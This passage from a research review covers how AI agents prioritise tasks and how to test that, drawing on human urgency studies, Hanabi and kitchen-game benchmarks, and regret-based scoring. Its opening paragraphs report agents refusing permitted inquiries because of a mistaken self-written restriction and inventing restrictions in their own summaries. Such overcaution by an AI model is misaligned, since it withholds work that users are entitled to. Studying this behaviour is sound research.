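Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of a false restriction by giving Qwen3-Max a note that wrongly forbade it to contact anyone. The agent made the permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 attempts with the false note, and in 60 of 60 after they corrected it. When the relevant records came after the false note, together with a statement that the agent no longer had to wait, it made the inquiry in 51 of 60 attempts. It never contacted anyone when real rules forbade it. The experiment shows that a mistaken note can stop useful work, but it did not measure how often agents write such notes.

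Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, found restrictions with no basis in the rules in 1.2% to 2.4% of the summaries that two small open models wrote for themselves partway through a task. On new tasks, replacing the false restriction with neutral text did not significantly change how often the agent asked for confirmation, but stating the true permission stopped most of these requests. It was easier to prevent the false restrictions by changing the original instructions. When Chu replaced "Some actions need approval" with an explanation of where such requirements come from, the share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3%.

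Making agents less cautious in general could do harm. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) asked ten models whether an assistant should go ahead with a proposed action. The models held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where most human judges would have acted, but chose to act in 20% to 59% of the cases where most judges would not. All ten also asked for permission less often when they had to do the task themselves.

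### Calling tools one by one or together

An assistant can also lose time within a single request. *TPS-Bench* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 200 requests that combine several jobs, such as checking holiday dates, recommending a destination and planning the trip. The agent chooses up to ten of 141 tools and decides which to call first and which to call together. The easy requests combine up to five loosely related jobs, while the hard ones have up to 50, some of which depend on the results of others.

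Suppose a model takes 5 seconds to choose its next calls, and three searches take 4, 6 and 10 seconds. Running them one by one takes 35 seconds, and running them together takes 15. If the 10-second search needs the result of the 4-second one, the agent should run the 4-second search first and then the other two together, which takes 24 seconds. Running all three at once would be quicker, but the 10-second search would lack the result it needs.

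Xu and colleagues measured the time, the number of rounds of tool calls and the share of jobs completed, as judged by another language model. Its scores agreed fairly well with people's (a correlation of 0.84). These are the results for the hard requests:

| Model | Jobs completed | Rounds of calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 64.7% | 35.0 | 218 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.0% | 6.0 | 343 |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.7% | 3.1 | 226 |
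| Kimi-K2 | 52.3% | 19.7 | 217 |
| GPT-4o | 45.1% | 2.5 | 77 |
| QwQ-32B | 29.4% | 1.1 | 171 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.8% | 2.4 | 42 |

Xu and colleagues contrast GLM-4.5, which worked slowly and mostly made one call at a time, with GPT-4o, which was fast but completed less. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show much. DeepSeek-R1 also did almost as well as GLM-4.5 in a sixth of the rounds. Running the same model both ways is a better test, and GLM-4.5 completed 63.1% of the jobs when it could make calls together and 71.8% when it made them one by one. For DeepSeek-R1, working one by one raised the average time from 362 to 424 seconds. QwQ-32B shows the danger of haste most clearly, since it often called every tool at once, including those that needed another tool's result.

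Agents also have limited opportunities to call tools in parallel. *SPORK* (2026) reports that in two common agent benchmarks, only 15% to 25% of tool calls could run at the same time as the call before them.

Xu and colleagues then trained the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 100 examples, rewarding it for completing jobs and for making calls together. After training, it completed 33.1% of the jobs, up from 26.8%, and took 14% less time. Better scheduling may not be the main reason, since the number of rounds fell only from 2.4 to 2.1, while the model became much better at choosing tools and wrote less than half as much text.

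None of the requests in TPS-Bench has a deadline, and the order of jobs matters only because some depend on others. An agent could do well on the benchmark without having to choose which of two deadlines to meet.

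## How people order tasks and what they expect of a partner

People's choices are an unreliable standard for how an agent should order tasks. Some people pick a task because it is about to expire even when another has a larger reward, and doctors who choose their own next case can end up working more slowly. People's expectations of an agent still matter, because they plan their own work around what they expect it to do. Players in the burger game, for example, complained that the agent didn't serve dishes by urgency, which they seemed to assume was the right order.

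### The mere urgency effect

People often have good reasons to do an urgent task before an important one. Zhu, Yang and Hsee (2018) list several in *The Mere Urgency Effect*: the important task may be harder, the urgent one may bring a reward sooner and more certainly, or the person may plan to do both. In five experiments, they tested whether people still favour urgent tasks when none of these reasons applies.

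In one experiment, described in a Washington Post article on ScienceAlert, the experimenters offered 124 people a choice between two product reviews to write, one for three chocolates and the other for five. When the reward was the only difference, almost everyone chose the five chocolates. Another group heard that they had 10 minutes to finish one review and 24 hours to finish the other. A computer appeared to assign the rewards at random but always gave the urgent review three chocolates. In this group, 31% chose the urgent review.

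The marketing newsletter Why We Buy gives more exact figures, 13.3% without the deadlines and 31.3% with them. These match 8 out of 60 people and 20 out of 64, and the two groups add up to the 124 participants. If the groups were divided this way, the deadlines raised the share choosing the worse reward by 18 percentage points. With groups this small, the true effect could be from about 4 to 32 points.

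Other experiments used money. In one, the urgent task paid 12 cents and the other paid 16. Government Executive's *'Urgency Bias' Is Killing Your Productivity* (2018) describes another that offered a $20 gift card for the urgent task and a $25 gift card for the other. The article adds that the work took about three minutes, so even the urgent task had about seven minutes of slack.

Participants could do only one of the two tasks, so choosing the urgent one was an ordering error with a regret of two chocolates. It was not an out-of-order choice, because no task with an earlier deadline was waiting. If participants could have done both, starting with the urgent task would have been sensible, since they would still have had almost 24 hours for the other. The experiment doesn't show that people are generally wrong to do urgent tasks first. More than two thirds of the people who saw the deadlines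 still chose the better reward.

The effect depends on what people are paying attention to. *People tend to choose impractical and ineffective approaches to tasks and deadlines* (Ercolano, 2018) reports that it was stronger in people who generally felt busy and weaker when the experimenters reminded participants of the rewards as they chose.

Ercolano also describes the mere deadline effect, a related mistake that Zhu studied with other colleagues. In three experiments, people who had a distant deadline for a task such as organising a party thought the task was harder and committed more time and money to it, even though the deadline was unrelated to its difficulty. The effect was weaker for well-defined tasks and for people with relevant experience. Someone who makes this mistake will underestimate how much slack there is in the tasks that can wait.

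### When people put importance first

Wu (2024), in *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance*, found the opposite bias in a game with real deadlines. Each round had six tasks that took 5 turns each, with deadlines between turn 5 and turn 30. Players could finish at most three to five of the tasks in time. They earned points for each task they finished and a bonus of up to a dollar that depended on their score. One group arranged all the tasks in advance, while the other chose them one at a time and couldn't go back.

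| | Share of the best possible score |
|---|---|
| People who planned ahead (median) | 90% |
| People who chose one task at a time (median) | 81% |
| Program that always takes the most urgent task (average) | 85% |
| Program that always takes the most valuable task (average) | 82% |

Both groups gave more weight to points than to deadlines, especially the players who chose one task at a time instead of planning. Suppose a task worth 300 points is due at turn 10 and one worth 150 is due at turn 5. A player who starts with the 300-point task finishes it at turn 5, when the other expires, while starting with the 150-point task earns both rewards. The players who didn't plan would probably have done slightly better by going strictly by deadline.

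The benefit of planning may be smaller than it appears in the table. Wu excluded 81 of the 320 participants, mostly people who completed very few tasks, and 57 of those were in the planning group. Wu suggests that some of them had become frustrated with arranging a valid schedule and dismissed tasks. The results therefore leave out many of the people whom planning didn't help.

Wu suggests that players overvalued points because the tasks were hypothetical, which made the deadlines feel less real. Another possible explanation is that the game always displayed the points. A reminder of the rewards weakened the mere urgency effect, so people may give too much weight to whatever is most prominent. In the burger game, each order had a visible countdown, which may be one reason players judged the agent by urgency.

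In a second experiment, tasks took between 2 and 8 turns. Players again gave too much weight to points and neglected deadlines and task length. Letting them switch between unfinished tasks lowered their scores. The option to switch can't lower the best possible score, because a player can always choose not to use it.

The two researchers disagree about how useful it is to sort tasks in advance. Wu recommends something like the Eisenhower matrix, a grid that sorts tasks by urgency and importance. In the Government Executive article, Zhu says the matrix doesn't overcome the urgency bias, because people answer a message before they sort it. Software can avoid this problem by comparing all the tasks before starting any of them.

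Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they could pick up either habit. But the burger game is a poor test of the mere urgency effect, because the instructions in the 2025 version included putting urgent tasks at the top of the model's list. A model that rushed to an expiring order may simply have been following this instruction.

### Experts choosing their next case

People may also start with whatever is quickest. Rusou, Amar and Ayal (2020), in *The psychology of task management*, call this the "smaller tasks trap" and propose that people keep choosing smaller tasks even when a larger one would bring more benefit for the effort. Wu's players didn't show this preference, but doctors did in two studies of real work.

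Ibanez, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Discretionary Task Ordering*, analysed 2.4 million diagnoses by radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Each radiologist had a queue of cases but could take them out of order. They tended to pick cases they expected to finish quickly and to group similar cases together. They departed from the queue more often as they gained experience.

These departures made radiologists less productive. A simple comparison couldn't have established this, because radiologists might depart from the order more on days when the cases are hard. Ibanez and colleagues instead used the random assignment of cases to queues, which meant that chance affected how much opportunity each radiologist had to depart from the order, regardless of their speed. Picking the shortest cases was especially harmful, though the harm shrank as radiologists gained experience.

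This result is impossible in the simplest scheduling model. There, the order of cases doesn't change how long each one takes, so one doctor finishes the queue at the same time in any order. The loss must therefore come from something the model leaves out, such as the time spent looking through the queue and choosing. In support of this explanation, Ibanez and colleagues found that radiologists worked faster when similar cases happened to arrive together, but more slowly when they grouped the cases themselves.

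The trade publication Health Imaging quotes their estimate that keeping to the queue would have saved 2,494 hours a year and raised annual profits by 3%. But hospitals have other aims besides productivity. Taking short cases first can reduce the average wait even if the doctor reads fewer scans per hour, and a radiologist who skips ahead to a possible stroke may be right to accept some delay for other patients.

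In *Task Selection and Workload*, KC, Staats and colleagues (2020) studied a similar habit among emergency doctors. Under a heavier workload, people may choose easier tasks to get more done. Government Executive (2017) reports that in two years of research, people worked faster as their workload grew, partly because they chose tasks they could finish quickly. But as doctors' preference for easy patients grew, their productivity fell over time.

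Staats's explanation is that doctors who keep choosing easy cases miss the chance to learn from difficult ones. This is plausible, but the difficult patients may also have become sicker while they waited and taken longer to treat. If Staats is right, choosing easy tasks could be a mistake for a doctor but not for an agent whose model doesn't learn from its work.

The research also included a laboratory study, but the field study deserves more weight. On Many Co-Authors, a website that records who handled the data in papers co-written by Francesca Gino, her three co-authors report that she was involved in collecting the laboratory data and that they never had access to the raw data. They report that she had no part in collecting the field data.

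### Preferring a partner who plays by familiar rules

Giurge and Bohns (2021), in *You Don't Need to Answer Right Away!*, found that people who receive non-urgent work emails overestimate how quickly the sender expects a reply. An assistant that guesses what its user wants could make the same mistake and interrupt important work to answer a message that could have waited.

Much of the evidence on what people want from an artificial partner comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and they can give only a limited number of hints. They have to work out their own cards from what a hint says and why their partner chose to give it. Players who share conventions can therefore learn much more from the same hint.

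In 2021, Siu and colleagues found that people preferred a rule-based Hanabi partner to one that had learned through training, although the teams' scores did not differ. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) suggests a possible reason. Designers build rule-based agents around human conventions, while most learned agents practise with copies of themselves. Two copies can develop habits that work well for them but that a person would not understand.

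The best rule-based Hanabi agents at the time also used an explicit model of the human player. They averaged 15 points when playing with people, while pairs of people on a Hanabi website averaged 17. The website's players probably have more practice than the average experiment participant, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

Later studies measure people's opinion of a partner separately from the score. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) had a wide range of Hanabi agents play with one another and calculated measures for each agent without using human players. It then used some of the same agents in experiments with people. One, SmartBot, follows common human conventions. Another, OBL1, roughly speaking, relies only on information from the game itself and doesn't interpret its partner's behaviour. If a person gives OBL1 a hint that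 means more than its literal content, OBL1 misses the extra meaning.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems and how much the pair feels like a team. In one of its three studies, 94 people played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent derived from human play, and two with a learned agent. Unlike most learned agents, this one was trained with the rule-based agent and could have picked up some of its human habits, so comparing the two does not fully separate the effects of rules and learning. Two games also give people little time to get used to an unfamiliar style.

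People's preference for the rule-based agent in Hanabi is only indirect evidence that they want predictable partners. A rule-based agent can be hard to predict if its partner doesn't know the rules, and a learned agent can become predictable with practice. People may also have liked the rule-based agent for other reasons, such as feeling that it responded to their hints. Hanabi has no deadlines, so the preference is weak evidence about which task people want a partner to do first.

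### Planning around a partner

The argument for predictability is more direct when two cooks share a kitchen. Suppose a lettuce burger takes 15 steps and is due at step 20, and a beef burger takes 20 steps and is due at step 25. Each cook can finish either burger in time, but not both. If they each make a different one, they earn 15 + 20 = 35 points. If both make the lettuce burger, they serve one and miss the beef order, for 15 − 10 = 5 points. If both make the beef burger, they earn 20 − 10 = 10 points.

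It doesn't matter which burger the agent makes, as long as its partner makes the other. If the partner knows that the agent always takes the most urgent order, they can start the beef burger immediately. If both cooks instead pick at random, they choose the same burger half the time, and the average score falls to

½ × 35 + ¼ × 5 + ¼ × 10 = 21.25

Waiting to see what the agent does isn't much better. The beef burger has only 5 steps of slack, so a partner who watches for 6 steps before starting it will be too late.

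The team therefore loses almost 14 points when the agent is unpredictable, although neither burger is a bad choice in itself. The agent could avoid this loss by following the earliest-deadline-first rule, by always making the beef burger, or by saying what it is about to do, provided its partner understands in time. The rule is useful because the partner knows it, so an agent that switches to a better rule without warning may do worse at first.

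### Choices, expectations and results

An agent's best first move can differ depending on whether it aims to copy what people do, do what a partner expects or get the best result. Suppose one cook has three orders at step 0. A beef burger takes 20 steps and is due at step 10, so it can't be finished on time. A lettuce burger takes 15 steps and is due at step 20, and a beef-and-lettuce burger takes 40 steps and is due at step 60.

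| First order | Reason for choosing it | Best score still reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Beef-and-lettuce | It is worth the most points, which Wu's players tended to favour | 25 − 20 = 5 |
| Beef | It has the least time left, as a partner watching the countdowns might expect | 25 − 20 = 5 |
| Lettuce | The cook can finish it and still make the beef-and-lettuce burger | 15 + 25 − 10 = 30 |

An agent could learn to make the first choice if it is trained to imitate people, or the second if it is trained on partners' ratings. A partner who checks how long beef takes to cook would not expect the second choice, so more information would resolve some disagreements.

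With a second cook, the score also depends on what the partner expects the agent to do. Suppose the partner is already holding cooked beef and needs only 5 steps to assemble and serve the burger. The partner could fill the beef order while the agent makes the other two, and the team would earn 15 + 20 + 25 = 60 points. But the partner may leave the beef order alone, assuming that the agent will take it because it is the most urgent. If the agent then starts with the lettuce burger, the team scores 30. To get the other 30 points, the agent would have to tell its partner within the first 5 steps that it is skipping the beef order.

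## How to test whether an agent orders tasks well

A team's final score is weak evidence of how well an agent chooses between orders, because it also depends on things such as how efficiently the agent moves and whether its partner burns the beef. Regret is a more direct measure because it compares each choice with the alternatives the agent had at that moment.

### Calculating regret

Let s be the state of the kitchen when the agent chooses: the time, the open orders, any half-made burgers and the points scored so far. V(s) is the best final score still reachable from that state, and Q(s,a) is the best one still reachable after the agent chooses task a. Then

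regret = V(s) − Q(s,a)

V(s) is the highest Q(s,a) among the available tasks, so the best choice has a regret of 0. In the invented two-order kitchen, V is 35 and Q for the lettuce burger is 5, so its regret is 35 − 5 = 30.

With a few orders, a program can find these values by trying every sequence. For longer lists, it can take a shortcut if one cook never idles and all the orders are open from the start. The elapsed time then depends only on which burgers the cook has made, not on their sequence, so the program can work out the best continuation once for each set of finished burgers. Ten orders have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such sets but millions of sequences.

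Regrets also add up over a game. Each bad choice lowers the best score still reachable, and so does time wasted between choices. If nothing happens by chance,

V at the start − final score = total regret + points lost between choices

In the two-order kitchen, waiting 6 steps for the model to respond lowers V from 35 to 5 before the agent has chosen anything, so all 30 lost points are due to latency.

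*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) is a precedent from chess. It judged people's moves in endgames with few pieces, for which computers have already worked out the result of perfect play. Most other chess positions are far too complicated for this, as are many kitchen tasks.

### When the best result is uncertain

If orders arrive at random, Q should average over the orders that might arrive. Otherwise the test would penalise the agent for not predicting the future. For example, a cook might miss a lettuce burger ordered at step 5 because they started a 40-step burger at step 0. In hindsight, waiting 5 steps would have gained 25 points. If such an order comes in one game out of ten, and waiting is otherwise harmless, the regret of starting immediately is 2.5 points. Q should also average over a partner's possible next moves, unless the partner follows a script.

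The agent may also lack information about the present. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits regret into a part that comes from using the available information badly and a part that comes from missing information. Suppose a beef burger is due at step 25 and is equally likely to take 20 or 30 steps, while a lettuce burger takes 15 and is due at step 20. Starting with beef either earns 20 − 10 = 10 points or loses 20, for an average of −5. Starting with lettuce earns 5 either way. An agent that knew the duration would pick the better option each time and average 7.5. An agent that starts with beef without knowing the duration therefore has an average regret of 12.5. Of this, 10 points come from choosing beef when lettuce had the higher average, and 2.5 from not knowing the duration.

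When there are too many possible orderings to check them all, the researcher has to estimate the value of each next step (Q) by searching. In *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026) scored each possible next step by the best complete solution that could follow it. One of their tasks was ordering jobs on a single machine to minimise weighted lateness. They used an exact solver where it was fast enough, and otherwise a tree search that discards impossible moves and merges duplicates. With a small language model proposing the moves, they estimated that 64 tries would find a solution within 5% of the best in 89% of cases.

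In the remaining cases, the search could underestimate regret by missing a better alternative, or overestimate it by missing the best way to continue after the agent's choice. It therefore makes sense to search equally hard after every option and not to draw strong conclusions from small estimated regrets.

### Two agents in two kitchens

Suppose one agent starts with the lettuce burger in both invented kitchens and plays perfectly afterwards. Another always follows the earliest-deadline-first rule.

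| Measure | Lettuce first | Earliest deadline first |
|---|---|---|
| Final score, two orders | 5 | 35 |
| Final score, three orders | 25 | 5 |
| Deadlines met in total | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Weighted lateness, two orders | 300 | 0 |
| Weighted lateness, three orders | 1,225 | 1,000 |
| Agreement with the rule | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Regret of the first choice | 30 and 0 | 0 and 20 |

Measuring agreement with the rule gives a misleading score for both agents. The lettuce-first agent has an agreement score of zero in the three-order kitchen, even though no other choice there was better. The rule has a perfect agreement score, even though it lost 20 points there. These scores also stay the same however often each situation occurs. If the test used the three-order kitchen twice and the two-order kitchen once, the lettuce-first agent would earn 55 points and the rule 45, but the lettuce-first agent's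 agreement score would still be zero.

The share of deadlines met can't distinguish between the two agents, because it ignores what each order is worth. For example, on Zakerian's roadside servers, an earliest-deadline-first scheduler that chose servers at random finished 84.9% of all tasks on time and Zakerian's rule finished 83.4%, but the rule scored higher because it finished more of the time-critical tasks.

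Weighted lateness multiplies each order's delay by its importance, which here is the difference in points between serving the order and missing it. The measure counts expired orders as only late, so the deadline rule does better on it even in the three-order kitchen, where that rule scores 20 points less.

How often an agent makes the best choice is a better measure than how often it follows a rule, but it still counts every mistake equally. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, calculated exact regrets for 324 scenarios in which a model decides three times whether to rely on, check or help an unreliable partner. Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the best option 93.2% of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 90.1%, but Gemini's mistakes were so much worse that its average regret was 3.7% of the difference between the best and worst options, three times DeepSeek's 1.2%.

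Dividing regret by that difference makes it possible to combine scenarios with very different losses. In the burger kitchens, it would hide the gap between the 30-point and 20-point errors, because both would become 100%.

A low rating from human users might have nothing to do with the order in which an agent works. In *MindAgent*, a 2023 paper by Gong, Huang and colleagues, 12 people playing a kitchen game filled a larger share of food orders with artificial helpers than alone. But they enjoyed the game less with more helpers, and often felt sidelined.

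### Existing tests

That game, CuisineWorld, is also an early test of how well a language model handles a stream of orders. The model directs two to four cooks in a text-based kitchen where orders expire. Gong and colleagues ran each of 12 levels at five order-arrival rates and averaged the share of orders completed. For GPT-4 with two cooks, the share fell from 94% at the slowest rate to 32% at the fastest.

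Across the 12 levels, the cooks completed 125 of 133 orders at the slowest rate and 123 of 384 at the fastest. The share completed fell mostly because there were more orders. A better choice of orders might have allowed the cooks to complete more than 123, but the score can't show this because Gong and colleagues compared GPT-4 with other language models and not with a simple rule or the best possible result.

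*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined the steps within a single dish. Two agents work in separate parts of a kitchen and only one knows the recipe, so they must ask each other for help. For each of 30 dishes, the researchers listed the most efficient sequences of actions. An agent's progress score depends on how much of a sequence it completes in the right order, with a penalty for unnecessary actions. If a sequence has five actions and the agent does the first three, then puts an egg on the counter instead of the chopped tofu, it scores 0.6. Two other measures give the share of required requests for help that the agent makes correctly and the share it answers correctly.

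GPT-4o completed 94% of the simplest dishes and 4% of the most complex ones, while ten human participants did almost perfectly at every level. Most models responded to requests better than they made them. They usually made the first request correctly but did worse later in the recipe. When Sun and colleagues moved a later step to the beginning, most of this decline disappeared, so the agents seem to have lost their place in the recipe.

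These measures work less well for testing how an agent chooses between orders, because the researchers must list every good sequence. In the three-order kitchen, making the lettuce burger and then the beef burger earns 25 points, and so does the reverse. If the list included only one of these sequences, an agent that chose the other would lose marks even though it earned the same points.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) introduced Proactivity-Gym, which tests prioritisation more directly. It simulates a personal assistant's work over 7 to 10 days and measures whether the assistant does urgent work first and postpones competing tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 51.7% and the other eight models scored below 20%, but the researchers had turned reasoning off. The score doesn't measure how much harm each wrong choice did.

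### Building a test

A better test would start with kitchens that are small enough to solve exactly and differ from each other as little as possible. The table below uses the same rules as the invented kitchens, with a beef burger (20 steps, 20 points) and a lettuce burger (15 steps, 15 points).

| What changes | Lettuce due | Beef due | Best choice | Regret of the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
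| Nothing: there is plenty of time | 60 | 40 | Either | 0 |
| Less slack for beef | 60 | 25 | Beef | 30 |
| Less slack for lettuce | 20 | 40 | Lettuce | 25 |
| Overload: both deadlines are tight | 20 | 25 | Beef | 5 |
| Overload, and lettuce is worth 30 points | 20 | 25 | Lettuce | 10 |
| A second beef order arrives while the cook makes the first | 60 | 45 | Beef | 30 |

The last row covers the choice at step 20, just after the cook finishes the first beef burger. An agent that always makes beef loses points when the lettuce burger has little slack. The earliest-deadline-first rule fails under the ordinary overload but makes the right choice for the wrong reason when the lettuce burger is worth 30 points. To catch accidental successes like this, the researcher should create many versions with different numbers and dishes. Listing the same orders in a different sequence also tests consistency,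 which the triage models with circular preferences lacked.

Repeating the test under different conditions helps to find the cause of any regret:

| Condition | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The clock stops while the model thinks | Losses disappear | Latency |
| The model can no longer override the program | Regret stays the same | The program's fixed rule |
| The model can no longer override the program | Regret disappears | Bad or late overrides |
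| The model receives the true durations | Regret disappears | Poor estimates of duration |
| The clock stops, and the model has the true durations and picks every order | Regret remains | The model's judgement |

The causes can also combine. If an agent is both slow and wrong about durations, fixing only one problem may not help much, so it is worth testing every combination of conditions.

Stopping the clock on Gaia2's simulated phone separated failures caused by slow decisions from other failures. In a kitchen test, the researcher can also calculate the regret of each choice for both the state the model saw and the state when the program acted on its answer. If a choice was right for the first state but wrong for the second, it was out of date by the time the program acted on it.

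Turning off the overrides matters because a model's results depend on its surrounding program. Oh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 scored 21.1% higher at doing urgent work first in OpenClaw than in Claude Code. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026), agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The study compared three surrounding programs, and OpenCode had the highest average with one model while pi had the highest with another. Reports of prioritisation tests should therefore name both the model and the surrounding program.

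Before giving the agent the tasks' true durations, the researcher should ask it for its own estimates. If the estimates are wrong but supplying the true durations doesn't change how the agent orders the tasks, it probably wasn't using durations at all. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko mention a related test, BAGEN, which checks whether agents warn when they are unlikely to finish within their budget.

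How an agent is told about time limits also matters. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), negotiating agents often failed to reach a deal when they were told the time limit only once, but the same model reached agreement when the limit was a number of turns. Repeated reminders that time was short, without any numbers, worked better than a countdown. A kitchen test could include similar reminders, as long as they don't reveal which order is urgent.

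### Rules, players and ratings

Comparing the agent with a simple rule shows whether the model adds anything. The researcher should choose the rule on practice kitchens, because choosing it after seeing the test results gives the rule an unfair advantage. Cao and colleagues used the single rule that worked best across all their factories. Using the best rule for each factory would have set a harder standard, but no scheduler could have known in advance which rule that would be.

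Human players need the same information as the agent. Sun and colleagues showed people the contents of the agents' prompts in a more readable form. People should also play both with the clock running and with it stopped, because someone who is quick at the controls may not be better at choosing orders.

Other people can then rate replays that hide names and run at the same speed, so that they don't know who played. Some raters should see how long each burger takes, while others see only the countdowns. If raters complain about choices that had no regret, but stop once they know the durations, they had been judging by the countdowns. If the complaints continue, the raters may want a more predictable partner or dislike something unrelated to the order of tasks.

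Language models would be cheaper raters than people, but findings by Oh and colleagues suggest they may give too little weight to whether an assistant respects the user's wishes. Model judges' trust ratings closely followed how well the assistant did its tasks (a correlation of 0.70) and stayed fairly high even when it often took more or less initiative than the user wanted. Among 30 human participants, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an assistant that had respected the user's wishes stopped doing so, even though the results were correct.

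### How many runs are enough

The same agent can get quite different results when it repeats a test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's best and worst success rates differed by 2.2 to 6 percentage points. Setting the models' randomness to zero didn't remove the variation.

A common approximation for the number of runs each agent needs is

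16 × sd² / gap²

where sd is the standard deviation between runs and gap is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as was typical for the coding agents, a 2-point gap takes 9 runs and a 1-point gap takes 36.

Each of those runs averages over 500 tasks, so the score from a single burger game will vary far more. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 10-point gap takes 16 × 20² / 10² = 64 games per agent, and detecting a 5-point gap takes 256. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared agents using three runs each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Separating two agents on the same model would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

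Testing both agents in the same kitchens with the same arrivals reduces the number of games needed. If their scores on the same kitchen have a correlation of 0.5, 32 games per agent are enough instead of 64.

The researcher must also decide whether to repeat the same kitchens or add new ones. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between tasks rather than from repeated attempts at the same task. If it is close to 1, an agent gets nearly the same score each time it plays a given kitchen, so new kitchens are more informative. If it is close to 0, most of the variation comes from chance, and a single game is weak evidence of how the agent handles that kitchen. The researcher should count games rather than individual choices either way, because one early mistake can affect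 every later choice.
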